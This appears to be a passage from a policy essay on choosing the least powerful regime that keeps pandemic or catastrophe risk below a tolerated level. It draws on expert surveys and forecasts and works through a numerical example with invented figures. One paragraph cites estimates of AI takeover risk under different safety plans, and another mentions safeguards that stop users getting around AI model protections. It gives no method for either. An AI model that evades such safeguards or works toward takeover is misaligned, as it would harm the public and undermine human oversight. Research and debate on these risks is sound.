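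The threshold for "catastrophic" was also much lower than Bostrom's. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of a year's world GDP. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced probability estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

The study suggests that many experts think moderate measures would help but leave a lot of risk. It provides very little evidence about which regime would be sufficient, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law. They acknowledge that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and that the figures summarise what experts believe, not how often such disasters happen.

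Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, comes closer to comparing regimes. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75 per cent if almost nobody makes an effort. His estimate for even the most ambitious plan exceeds a limit of 1 per cent. But these are one person's estimates, and each plan combines many measures.

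Asking about specific measures is more useful. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 successful forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and stopped users from getting around safeguards, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

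The median expert therefore thought these measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk without any world authority. The experts could easily be wrong. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

### A worked example with three invented regimes

The following example, in which every figure is invented, shows how the steps fit together. The catastrophe is an engineered pandemic that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity, the period is 20 years and the tolerated risk is 1 per cent.

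There are three candidate regimes. The first is licensing, in which every country with DNA suppliers requires them to screen orders and customers. The second, an inspectorate, adds international inspectors who may enter any supplier or high-risk laboratory with a day's notice. The third, a world authority, adds constant surveillance of everyone with the relevant training and the power to override governments.

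| Route | Risk under existing arrangements (range) | Share left by licensing | Share left by inspectorate | Share left by world authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 5% (0.5–50%) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| State programmes | 0.3% (0.03–3%) | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Laboratory accidents | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The ranges are wide, but Righetti's 90 per cent range for a much smaller epidemic already spans a factor of 70.

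On the central figures, the inspectorate leaves 5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.68 per cent. Licensing leaves 1.85 per cent and fails. The world authority leaves 0.09 per cent, so it passes, but it isn't minimal because the inspectorate passes with less power.

The next step is to remove powers from the inspectorate. Without inspectors, only licensing is left, which fails. Suppose inspectors without licensing would leave 40 per cent of the risk from small groups. That alone is 2 per cent, so this version fails too. But if the total risk rose only to 0.8 per cent when inspectors gave a week's notice, they would not need the right to arrive within a day, and the minimum would be an inspectorate that gives a week's notice.

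A tenfold change in the tolerated risk changes the answer completely. At 10 per cent, existing arrangements are sufficient, since they leave 5.4 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, only the world authority is sufficient. Tenfold changes in the risk from each route have less uniform effects. With the tolerated risk back at 1 per cent, the remaining risks are:

| Change | Existing arrangements | Licensing | Inspectorate | World authority | Least powerful sufficient regime |
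|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.68% | 0.09% | Inspectorate |
| Small groups × 10 | 50% | 15% | 5.2% | 0.54% | World authority |
| Small groups ÷ 10 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.23% | 0.05% | Existing arrangements |
| State programmes × 10 | 8.1% | 4.6% | 2.0% | 0.36% | World authority |
| State programmes ÷ 10 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 0.54% | 0.06% | Inspectorate |
| Accidents × 10 | 6.3% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.18% | Inspectorate |
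| Accidents ÷ 10 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.65% | 0.08% | Inspectorate |

The result depends most on the risk from small groups. Across the plausible range of that risk, the minimum goes from no new powers to an authority that can override every government. With the other inputs at their central values, existing arrangements are sufficient up to a small-group risk of 0.6 per cent, licensing up to about 2.2 per cent and the inspectorate up to about 8.3 per cent. These break-even points are more useful than the totals because people can use them to see which observations should change their minds.

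Using only the central figures can also understate the average risk. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the small-group risk is 5 per cent, a 25 per cent chance that it is 0.5 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. The inspectorate then leaves an average risk of about 1.7 per cent, because the high figure adds far more than the low one takes away. If this average must stay within the tolerated risk, the inspectorate is not enough and the world authority becomes the minimum. Uncertainty can therefore increase the amount of power that seems necessary, and research can reduce that amount.

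### Which study would be worth most?

A study is worth paying for if its results could lead to a better decision. To calculate how much better, we also need the risk that each regime creates. Suppose that over 20 years the inspectorate adds a 0.05 per cent risk of lasting tyranny and the world authority adds 1 per cent, and that tyranny would be as bad as the pandemic.

Without further research, the world authority has the lowest total risk, at about 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the inspectorate. If a perfect study revealed the true risk from small groups, the inspectorate would turn out to be the better choice in three cases out of four. Choosing on the basis of the study's findings would reduce the average total risk by about 0.4 percentage points, to about 0.8 per cent. A perfect study of state programmes or laboratory accidents alone would not help with this decision,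 because the world authority would remain the best choice whatever the study found.

Researchers can measure whether amateurs are able to do the laboratory work, though no study can measure how many people are willing to attack. In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to AI models affected people's laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and that their estimates moved closer together. The forecasters would expect such an outbreak to be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

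A doubling could matter even though it is small compared with the hundredfold range in the example. If the small-group risk rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the inspectorate would leave a risk of about 1.2 per cent and would no longer be sufficient. These trials also go out of date quickly because AI models improve.

Testing DNA suppliers might be a better use of a small budget. If adversarial tests showed that licensing stopped 90 per cent of the risk from small groups instead of 70, the remaining risk would be 0.85 per cent on the central figures, and licensing would be sufficient without international inspectors. The tests would cost little compared with an inspectorate, and governments could repeat them every year.

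### Do the numbers give false precision?

A table of guesses looks more scientific than it is. A minister might quote the inspectorate's 0.68 per cent without the range, or an official who wanted a world authority could choose inputs that favoured one. The list of routes may also be incomplete. If unlisted routes added a third of a percentage point to the risk, and the inspectorate did nothing about them, the total risk would exceed the limit. Such omissions matter more for narrow regimes, since a general authority might be able to respond to a threat nobody had foreseen.

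One way to avoid estimating probabilities is to count the conditions each plan needs to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for the plans that depend on the fewest conditions, and cites a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that favours building the ability to halt AI development. Counting is simpler, but it treats an easy condition and a nearly impossible one as equal. A plan with three independent conditions, each 90 per cent likely to be met, has a 73 per cent chance of success, yet counting would rank it below a plan with a single condition that is 10 per cent likely to be met.

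The best reply to the objection is that people who refuse to estimate still rely on unstated assumptions that nobody else can check. Given the example's other figures, someone who says that only a world authority would be sufficient is assuming that small groups pose a risk of more than about 8.3 per cent, while someone who says that existing arrangements are sufficient is assuming that the risk is no more than 0.6 per cent. Once they have written down these assumptions, they can argue about the evidence for each figure instead of about world government in general.

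This reply justifies making estimates but not reporting them to two decimal places. Publishing the ranges and break-even points, with a separate allowance for unknown routes, would be more honest. Supporters and opponents of a world authority could also fill in the same table separately and then compare their entries. Saeri and colleagues suggest a similar method, adversarial collaboration, for disagreements that their survey could not resolve. If the two sides differed mainly over how well DNA screening works, they could design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.
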